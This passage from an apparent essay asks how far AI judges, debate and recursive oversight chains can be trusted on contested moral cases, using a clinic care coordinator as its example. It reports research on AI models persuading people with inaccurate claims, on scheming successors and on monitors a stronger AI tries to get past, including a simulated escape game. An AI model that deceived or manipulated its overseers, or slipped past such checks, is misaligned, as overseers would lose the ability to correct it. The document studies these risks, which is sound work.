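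In one version, the models answered at the same time, then read each other's answers and could revise their own. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates.

In another version the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. It agreed with Claude straight away on nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude answered first, whereas Claude agreed straight away on only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. The two had agreed on 66% when neither could see the other's answer.

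The order could also change who got the blame. When all three models took part, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they cleared the person asking in more than 70% of cases. Moving Claude to second place removed this effect. GPT-4.1 also tended to stress personal autonomy and honesty, while the other two tended to stress empathy. If the clinic asked these models about the father, which one answered first might determine whether his independence or his daughter's concern got more attention.

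Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and newer models have replaced the three they tested, so their exact figures may not apply to current systems. But anyone who sets up a moral debate still has to choose an order and should test whether it affects the outcome.

We can't solve these problems by relying on a debater's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions and asked the models how likely they were to win. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, but both sides became more confident as the debates went on.

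### What a moral experiment can measure

Without an answer key, researchers can measure how far a debate moves its judges, whether the verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change, and how often judges agree, but not how often they are right. Carro and colleagues used factual questions in 2026 for this reason, noting that a change of mind on a subjective question would not necessarily be an improvement.

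Suppose 100 reviewers read a debate about the father, and the number who approve of the coordinator's silence falls from 60 to 35. The debate clearly persuaded people, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made them notice something important or undervalue the daughter's knowledge of the father.

Instability is more useful because it can count against a procedure even when nobody knows the right answer. Who spoke first doesn't affect whether the silence was right, so if swapping the speaking order reverses the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. A stable verdict is weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 was extremely stable when the models answered at the same time, which could equally reflect good judgment or stubbornness.

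Agreement has a similar weakness. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, when models that had first disagreed came to agree, the values they cited also became 30% to 60% more similar. One model may have convinced the other, or the other may simply have copied its reasons along with its verdict.

### Whether success with facts carries over to values

The best reason for optimism is that people corrected factual mistakes even on a subject where they had strong prior opinions. An opponent can expose a false claim about a patient just as it can expose one about masks, and many moral disagreements involve such claims. Debate also protected people who were already right. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of the adviser sessions, compared with 9% of the debates. A reviewer with decent but shaky moral judgment might benefit more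 from this protection than from any new argument.

But debate seems to work by passing on knowledge that the debaters have and the judge lacks. In the COVID-19 study, that knowledge was in the sources the debaters cited. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of AI judges, as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For debate to improve a judge's moral weighing in the same way, the debaters would need to be better at it than she is. Assuming that they are would beg the question, because this is what the reviewer wanted to find out about the coordinator.

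The first argument seems stronger when the dispute is about facts, and the second when it is about how much something should count. The experiments give the reviewer some reason to trust a debate about whether the clinic's message set a deadline, but almost no reason to trust a debate's effect on her view of how much a daughter's wishes should count. Researchers have not yet closed this gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which lack automatic scoring, to future work and says that better oversight would be most valuable there.

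### When the debater is very persuasive

AI systems are now more persuasive than the best human debaters, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in one-to-one text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

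The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

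This kind of persuasive strength makes a judge's assent weaker evidence, as it does with explanations from a model trained to be convincing. If a judge starts out accepting 60% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, and a more skillful debater wins her over in a share *p* of the cases where she would have refused, whether or not its argument is sound, her likelihood ratio changes from 3 to

(0.6 + 0.4*p*) / (0.2 + 0.8*p*)

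If *p* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.3, and if *p* is 0.9, it falls to 1.04. In the second case, the judge agrees nearly every time, so we learn almost nothing from her agreement.

Greater skill need not have this effect if it mostly helps the side that is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges answered more accurately when debaters were more persuasive, in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A skilled debater with the right answer could find the passage that proved it. The persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had no opponent, who might have pointed out the inaccurate claims. But when the question is how much distress matters, there is no passage to quote, and an opponent's greater skill may just move the judge toward the other side.

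The opponents also have to be well matched. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral and other subjective questions. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time even though every model argued both sides, so the verdicts depended partly on which model was arguing. The reviewer can reduce this problem by using two copies of one model, making them swap sides, and keeping their turns short.

Persuasion may also change the judge's own moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if the rating was low and a more lenient one if it was high. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes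 were still present two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for actions that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

The study is small. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, some of the change might have happened anyway when people rated the actions again, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. Such effects may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

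People rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking the reviewer whether a series of debates has changed her standards may not reveal much. The clinic could instead have her rate the same few cases before she starts judging debates and again some weeks later. If her ratings shift, the debates might be changing her standards, though the clinic still wouldn't know which set of ratings was better.

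## Chains of AI systems that oversee stronger ones

Debate still needs a person to judge the final question. As AI systems take on more work, there may be too many debates for people to judge, and some arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow. Recursive oversight would give more of the judging to AI systems, with each trusted system helping people oversee a more capable one.

### Two proposals from 2018

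The idea grew out of two proposals for training AI on tasks that people can't evaluate alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called theirs iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the hard question.
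4. The developers train the system to give the combined answer directly.

At first the system answers at random, so the person has to answer questions without its help. Once it has learned the simplest answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the system then learns those answers too. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of that person.

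In the father's case, the reviewer might ask one copy which treatment decisions are coming up, another how he reacted to his first diagnosis, and another who else the silence affects. She then has to combine their answers into an overall judgment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this step usually involves value judgments. In their example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, copies can estimate costs and delays, but somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. The method's only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the smaller ones. If the reviewer gives distress too much weight, the system will learn to do the same.

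To save her time, the developers train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, then use this model to produce the training data, so she may not do most of the combining herself. Christiano and colleagues tested this method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The system learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But the researchers point out that a hand-written program played the part of the person, so the results don't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

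Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In reward modeling, a model learns from a user's feedback to score an AI agent's behavior, and developers train the agent to earn high scores. In the recursive version, each agent helps the user evaluate the next one. For instance, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels could have earlier agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose.

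This proposal assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no. "Was the silence right?" is such a question, and checking the answer "yes" takes about as much wisdom as answering the question. Leike and colleagues say the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems true of explanations that cite facts, but it is less clear for moral weighing, where an explanation can convince people without being sound.

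The paper also sets aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow. This is reasonable in technical work, but the father, his daughter and the clinic may want different things, and choosing between them is a large part of the reviewer's problem.

### The chain as an induction

Leike and colleagues compare their method to proof by induction. A mathematician can prove that every whole number has some property by showing that the first one has it and that each number passes it on to the next. For moral judgment, the argument would run like this:

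1. People have good reason to trust the moral judgment of the first system.
2. If they have good reason to trust one system, then overseeing its successor with its help gives them good reason to trust the successor.
3. Therefore they have good reason to trust every system in the chain.

The recognition circle arises at both premises. To establish the first, somebody has to judge the first system's verdicts on contested cases, which the reviewer was already struggling to do with the coordinator's. The second requires a trusted system to recognize good judgment in a successor that can construct subtler arguments and will face cases its predecessor never met. In a chain of AI systems, the second premise is a new empirical claim at every step, whereas a mathematician proves it once for all numbers. People are least able to check the claim at the later steps. Unless something else supports these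 premises, the chain moves the circle to the choice of the first system and each later handover.

Developers have begun to use AI systems in research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to make a model less deceptive. On safety benchmarks, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

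*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such work could become a chain. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People delegate more of the research each time.

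This plan needs a first agent that isn't scheming. That isn't enough if the chain is meant to pass on practical wisdom, because an agent with no hidden objective can still give bad advice.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each step has a 98% chance of preserving sound moral judgment, losses are independent, and nobody ever repairs a loss. The chance that judgment is still sound is then about 67% after 20 steps (0.98²⁰) and 36% after 50. To keep it at 95% after 20 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, and developers would need to observe hundreds of steps to distinguish that rate from 98%.

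Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate in this way. They suggested that training could reduce them, for example by having agents look for earlier mistakes. The next table shows what happens if each step also has some chance of making unsound judgment sound again.

| Chance of repair at each step | Chance of sound judgment after 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 36% |
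| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

If *r* is the chance of repair, the chance of sound judgment settles at *r* / (*r* + 0.02), however long the chain gets. So even fairly weak correction makes a great difference.

But the overseers need evidence of which systems to correct. Suppose they can't tell sound judgment from unsound, and each step repairs 10% of the unsound systems but spoils an extra 10% of the sound ones. The chance of sound judgment after 20 steps is then about 46%, lower than if they had left the systems alone.

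Disagreement between a system and its predecessor is an obvious but ambiguous warning sign. Suppose a trusted coordinator would respect the daughter's request and its successor would not. The successor's judgment may have deteriorated, or it may have noticed something that the older system undervalued. Overseers can't resolve this by always siding with the older system, which would preserve the first system's mistakes, or with the newer one, which would leave any deterioration uncorrected. Contradictions and factual errors are clearer signs, but a system could come to weigh daughters' wishes quite differently without making either.

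*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a possibility called the Basin of Good Deference, in which AI systems that start out aligned, wise and competent enough make their successors more so. Redwood tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that such systems would manage the risks from AI, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats. But it is uncertain whether the basin exists, and says that reaching it may be very hard because people can't effectively check the work of making later systems trustworthy.

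The proposal keeps people in charge of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the world, which limits how much harm a chain with poor moral judgment could do. The systems would still make many smaller ethical decisions, as the coordinator does.

### When a chain beats direct oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when adding steps is worth the extra risk. They treat each step as a contest between a trusted overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Each model has two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill as an opponent. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

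1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A 400-point lead means winning about 10 contests in 11. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that catching flaws is easier than hiding them, so that an overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 400 points. People want to oversee a system that is 400 points more capable than the one they trust, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating both as an overseer and as an opponent. If the trusted system oversees the stronger one directly, the contest is even and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one system in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two systems in between, each step is more likely to succeed, but all three must, so the overall success rate falls to 56%.

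If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and a two-step chain only 6%. Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps helps only if checking is easier than deceiving when both sides are equally capable.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games to estimate the ratings. For an ability gap of 400 points, they calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps:

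| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side of a factual debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate result is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would be right 50% of the time. Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but random players almost never win those.

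The ratings themselves are more encouraging. More capable judges did better on a set of questions that people often get wrong, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. A developer might therefore gain more by improving the judge than by worrying about persuasive debaters, at least on factual questions. But on another set of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better.

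Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink. For example, a system that favors kind deceptions might approve a successor that favors them too, so the two losses would not be independent. Nobody has estimated these ratings for moral judgment, and doing so would require knowing which moral verdicts were flawed.

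### How approval hides mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain how a chain could fail even if no system in it tries to deceive anyone. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, are easy to supervise because almost anyone can do them. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

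Training a model on the approval of fallible reviewers removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model gives 100 bad moral verdicts, 60 with an obvious flaw and 40 with a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, and training eliminates whatever they catch. The model now gives fewer than half as many bad verdicts, 6 with obvious flaws and 36 with subtle ones. But the reviewers caught 58% of the original flaws, and at the same rates they would catch only 21% of those that remain, even though the model never tried to hide anything from them.

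Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why AI mistakes may be hard to spot. The mistakes may not look like human ones. For instance, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later systems may also use concepts that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

A body of evidence can mislead even if each piece of it is correct. If ten studies conclude that the next agent is safe and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Someone who treated the ten results as independent would be much too confident. A clinic could make the same mistake with ten different tests of a care coordinator if all the tests assume that patients who don't ask don't want to know.

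Most of this carries over to ethics. Contested ethical cases are fuzzy tasks, and the reviewer suspects that her judgment of them is systematically flawed. Splitting a case into parts doesn't remove the difficulty, because some parts are fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this holds in alignment research. In the father's case, the treatment deadline is easier to judge than the whole case, but it is doubtful that the same is true of how much his distress should count.

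Their point about learning from mistakes applies only partly to ethics, which often allows more attempts than alignment research but gives people less to learn from each one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake like that, because a wrong assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices. A clinic whose coordinator misjudges one family can usually change the coordinator before the next. But the staff may still disagree about whether the coordinator misjudged the family, even after they know what happened.

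Alignment research also has tasks with known answers that developers can use for practice. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight on finished research projects that the model hasn't seen, or on questions that an expert can answer and a novice can't. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests having AI systems run large numbers of experiments to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI. Such systems could plant thousands of factual errors and omissions in moral analyses and see which critics catch them. They couldn't do the same for analyses that give a moral consideration the wrong weight, so this would improve only part of moral oversight.

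### Progress without experiments

People have sometimes reached better moral views without having the right answers to check against, and AI systems might learn from how they did it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar suggestion in an online exchange with Wei Dai. Hubinger wanted to know how to train models to tell the truth about things nobody can verify. He observed that people have often discovered new truths, and he described four ways they do it.

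| How people make progress | Equivalent in training AI | Hubinger's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: some ideas solve real problems or predict experiments | Reward results that someone can check | Very important, but some fields advance without new experiments |
| Peer review: researchers judge one another's work | Reward answers that satisfy a grader or debate judge | Skeptical, because researchers learn to produce what reviewers like |
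| Good-faith inquiry: people who care about a problem work on it for a long time and share what they find | Let a model think at length, then train it on what it works out | Enthusiastic, though the training method is unsettled |
| Markets: people bet on ideas before the results are in | Train a model to forecast, then reward ideas that would change its forecasts | Works very well for people, and researchers have explored it too little for AI |

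Dai asked how this would work for philosophy. He wrote that outcomes and markets don't seem to apply there and that Hubinger had little faith in peer review, which left good-faith inquiry as the remaining option. But a model that trains on its own long reflections will improve only if it reflects well to begin with. Dai rejected the first premise of the induction because he thinks nobody has a model that is aligned and philosophically competent enough to start from.

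His objection seems right about contested ethical cases, although markets might be of some use. Forecasters could bet on what a panel of doctors, patients and families will conclude about the father's case after studying it for a year. The reviewer would then get a cheap estimate of careful opinion. But the market would pay whoever best predicted the panel, so if the panel gave too much weight to a peaceful summer, the price would too. (The use of outcomes in ethics raises separate problems.)

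Hubinger can fairly reply that philosophers have made progress without experiments. Nearly everyone now agrees that abolishing slavery was moral progress, and argument contributed to it. This shows that good-faith inquiry can work, but agreement took centuries, and people still disagree about many other moral questions. We also can't tell from this example whether a model's reflections resemble those of the people who opposed slavery or those of the many thoughtful people who defended it.

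Dai's larger worry is that AI systems will seem aligned and philosophically competent to most people, including the leaders of companies and governments, when they are not. He wrote that he was somewhat grateful current systems are obviously not good enough, presumably because people can still see that they shouldn't rely on them. A chain could produce systems like the ones he fears if each system learns to satisfy overseers who can't recognize subtle moral mistakes. Later systems would make fewer visible mistakes, and people would reasonably take this as a sign of growing wisdom.

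In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai adds that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Philosophers have not settled that question, so he thinks we should be uncertain about it for now. In a chain, an overseer that was properly uncertain about values might therefore be unable to vouch for its successor. If it vouched confidently anyway, people would have a reason to doubt its philosophical competence.

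Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, for three reasons. AI systems might advance philosophy quickly because it needs no laboratory. Superintelligent systems could also devise clever ways to produce philosophically competent AI. And a machine could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. This last point is a strong reason to think that a wise AI is possible. But by McGrath's distinction, an AI could have excellent moral judgment without anyone being in a position to know that it did. The methods devised by superintelligent systems would help only if people could already trust those systems.

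## Moral errors shared by the assistant and the model it checks

A reviewer who doesn't trust one AI assistant can consult several. If five AI judges all approve of the coordinator's silence, she will probably feel much more confident than if only one had. Their agreement is good evidence if each would probably have rejected a bad verdict that the others missed, but five approvals may be no better evidence than one if the judges all learned the same moral mistake.

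### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman's example of the problem is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but a thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept his view than his word alone does.

Let H be a claim, such as "the silence was wise", and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both accept it. Goldman's proof starts with the likelihood ratio for X's opinion. To take account of Y as well, it multiplies that by a second ratio:

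P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H and H is false)

A blind follower accepts everything X accepts, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and multiplying by the ratio changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong.

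Y can meet this condition by reaching the conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections X never considered, and finding that those objections fail. A good AI critic would be independent in the second way, because it would read the coordinator's reasoning but still be able to reject it.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume that experts are independent until she has reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, even if neither influences the other. This reason for caution seems even stronger for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

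### Followers who choose well

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. Suppose many sensible people accept whatever the forecaster predicts because they know he has a good record. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves. Their trust is then evidence that he is reliable, so it should make a newcomer more confident in his forecast, even though none of them has checked the weather.

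Coady is right about this, but what followers can show is limited. If the forecaster is right 90% of the time, a million well-informed followers could convince a newcomer that his forecasts deserve 90% confidence. They couldn't make her more confident than that, because they know nothing about whether today's forecast is one of his mistakes.

The objection also gives little support to AI judges. A model usually approves the coordinator's verdict without first studying the coordinator's record and deciding to trust it. The recognition circle also casts doubt on the ability to pick out a good adviser in contested ethical cases.

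Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case that is closer to AI judges, because nobody in it follows anyone else's opinion. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers equally likely, because there are only two pieces of evidence. On Barnett's view, if we could have predicted with certainty that some people would agree, their shared opinion counts only once. Five AI judges that learned the same way of weighing a daughter's wishes would likewise provide only one piece of evidence.

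### Five judges with a shared blind spot

Most AI judges probably share some errors but not others. Suppose five of them vote on whether verdicts are wise. In 10% of cases, a shared blind spot leads all five to the wrong answer. In the other 90%, each judge errs 20% of the time, independently of the others.

A single judge is wrong in 28% of cases (the 10% in the blind spot plus a fifth of the remaining 90%). The majority is wrong in every blind-spot case and in about 6% of the others, when at least three judges are wrong by chance. This comes to about 15% overall, so the panel makes roughly half as many mistakes as one judge. Eleven judges would lower this to 11%, but no panel can get below 10%, because every judge is wrong in the blind-spot cases.

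Here is how 10,000 cases would turn out:

| Vote | Majority right | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2,949 | 1,003 | 25% |
| 4–1 | 3,686 | 58 | 1.5% |
| 3–2 | 1,843 | 461 | 20% |

About 25% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about 9% of all split verdicts. A dissenting vote is reassuring here because it shows that the case is outside the blind spot. Judges vote unanimously on every blind-spot case but on only about a third of ordinary cases, so blind-spot cases make up a large share of unanimous verdicts. Adding judges increases that share, and with eleven judges, 56% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

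This result depends on how many cases the blind spot covers. If it covered only 1% of cases, unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 3% of the time and split verdicts about 9%. Unanimous verdicts are wrong more often than split ones only once the blind spot covers more than about 3% of cases. The example also makes the extreme assumption that no judge ever escapes the blind spot. So the reviewer shouldn't distrust unanimous verdicts as a rule, but she can't tell how far to trust them without some idea of how many mistakes the judges share.

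In Goldman's terms, a second judge on this panel adds evidence because it agrees with another judge more often when that judge is right (80% of the time) than when it is wrong (49%), a ratio of 1.6. If the judges were just as accurate but their mistakes were unrelated, the ratio would be 2.6.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared mistakes mostly on questions with known answers. Accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistakes.

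Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since a plausible wrong answer may mislead any model. But models' errors overlapped more if the models came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models' errors also overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

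Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

The five-judge example suggests one way this could happen. Suppose each judge's error rate in ordinary cases falls from 20% to 5%, but the blind spot stays the same. A single judge's overall error rate then falls from 28% to 14.5%. The correlation between two judges' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together) rises from 0.29 to 0.66, because more of the remaining errors come from the shared blind spot. The majority's error rate falls only from about 15% to 10%, so the panel loses most of its advantage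 over a single judge.

A developer can assemble a cheap panel of judges by asking one model the same question several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that these repeated votes add little independent information. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, which included misleading examples, the errors in repeated verdicts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

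Those correlations are for one model answering repeatedly, so we shouldn't expect them to be as high between different models. But panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have, which fits *SLMJury*, where the best panel barely beat the best single judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of AI system would make different mistakes. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no text. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other writing against lists of criteria. On 84 of the mistakes that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model,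 Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Shared errors were most common where Jev was most confident, so a reviewer couldn't avoid them by accepting only confident verdicts. A typical panel of judges also didn't do clearly better than its most accurate member in any of the conditions.

These are some of the most worrying figures on shared errors, but they are hard to apply to ethics. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human raters' combined verdict. Jev's 84 confident errors included 72 items that several people had each rated, and those raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72. On these items, the AI judges may have shared a mistake, or a defensible view that some of the raters also held. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out.

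### Judges that favor answers like their own

Shared errors also distort the scores that AI judges give to other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was legitimate, because models similar to the judge were often more accurate too. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although on a version of the test with known answers the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

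As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. It therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In recursive oversight, this means that if a new system has overcome a moral mistake its overseer still makes, the overseer will count the improvement as a fault.

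Models may also favor their own work over better work by people. Epoch AI, a research group, reported this in November 2026 after giving recent models tasks from its own work. A clinic should therefore be wary of using a copy of the coordinator to critique the coordinator's work.

An assistant that makes different mistakes from the model it checks can be more useful than its accuracy suggests. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more if the two had made different mistakes. The link was much weaker, but still present, after they accounted for differences in accuracy. So it may be worth choosing an assistant partly because it differs from the model it checks, at least where someone can check that the differences help.

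### Shared mistakes about values

If the coordinator and the critic both get the clinic's deadline wrong, the reviewer can discover this by opening the message. A correlated value error, a moral mistake that the assistant and the model it checks tend to make on the same cases, is much harder to discover. Suppose both models give too little weight to a frail man's claim to know about his own illness. The reviewer sees that they agree, but she has no message to check their judgment against.

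Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, found a way to expose some shared value errors without having to settle any contested question. They rewrote 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", with different pronouns and genders, then asked nine models from six families whether each version was fair or unfair.

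Every model called sentences about women fair more often than the same sentences about men, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Most favored non-binary people over men by a wider margin, and all judged sentences addressed to "you" more harshly than sentences in the third person. The models largely agreed on which versions to favor. A Google model and a Meta model ranked the versions almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.95. The clearest exception was a small DeepSeek model, which was also the least accurate.

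Whatever else fairness requires, a man who works as hard as a woman deserves as large a raise, so at least some of these verdicts must be wrong. This is good evidence that models from different companies share value errors, although most of the models tested were small or are now old. The clinic could run a similar test by changing the father's daughter to a son. But the method works only for details that everyone agrees are irrelevant, so the clinic couldn't use it to find out whether all the models give too much weight to children's wishes in general.

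*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) seems to offer more hope of finding judges with different values. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The scenes came from a survey of Americans based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, but ratings differed between companies. OpenAI's models, for example, rated disloyalty especially mildly.

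Kirgis also reports that models' moral foundations differ more from the human average as the models become more capable. At nearly every company, larger and more capable models gave less weight to loyalty and authority than people did, and more to care, fairness and liberty. This doesn't mean that the models differ more from each other, so it doesn't show that the most capable models would be the best checks on each other.

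If models were acquiring correlated errors in their values, we would expect their judgments to move away from people's in the same direction. We would also expect this if they were all improving on popular opinion, and the survey can't distinguish the two. A critic from another company might differ from the coordinator on some things, but both might still give family loyalty less weight than most people do. If most people are right about family loyalty, neither model would detect the mistake.

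### Why different values are not yet an independent check

Judges can disagree often without being useful to one another. Suppose Judge A is right 72% of the time, and the reviewer can get a second opinion from Judge B or Judge C. Each agrees with A on about 80% of cases.

| | Agrees with A when A is right | Agrees with A when A is wrong | Chance that A is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
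| Judge B | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge C | 95% | 41% | 86% |

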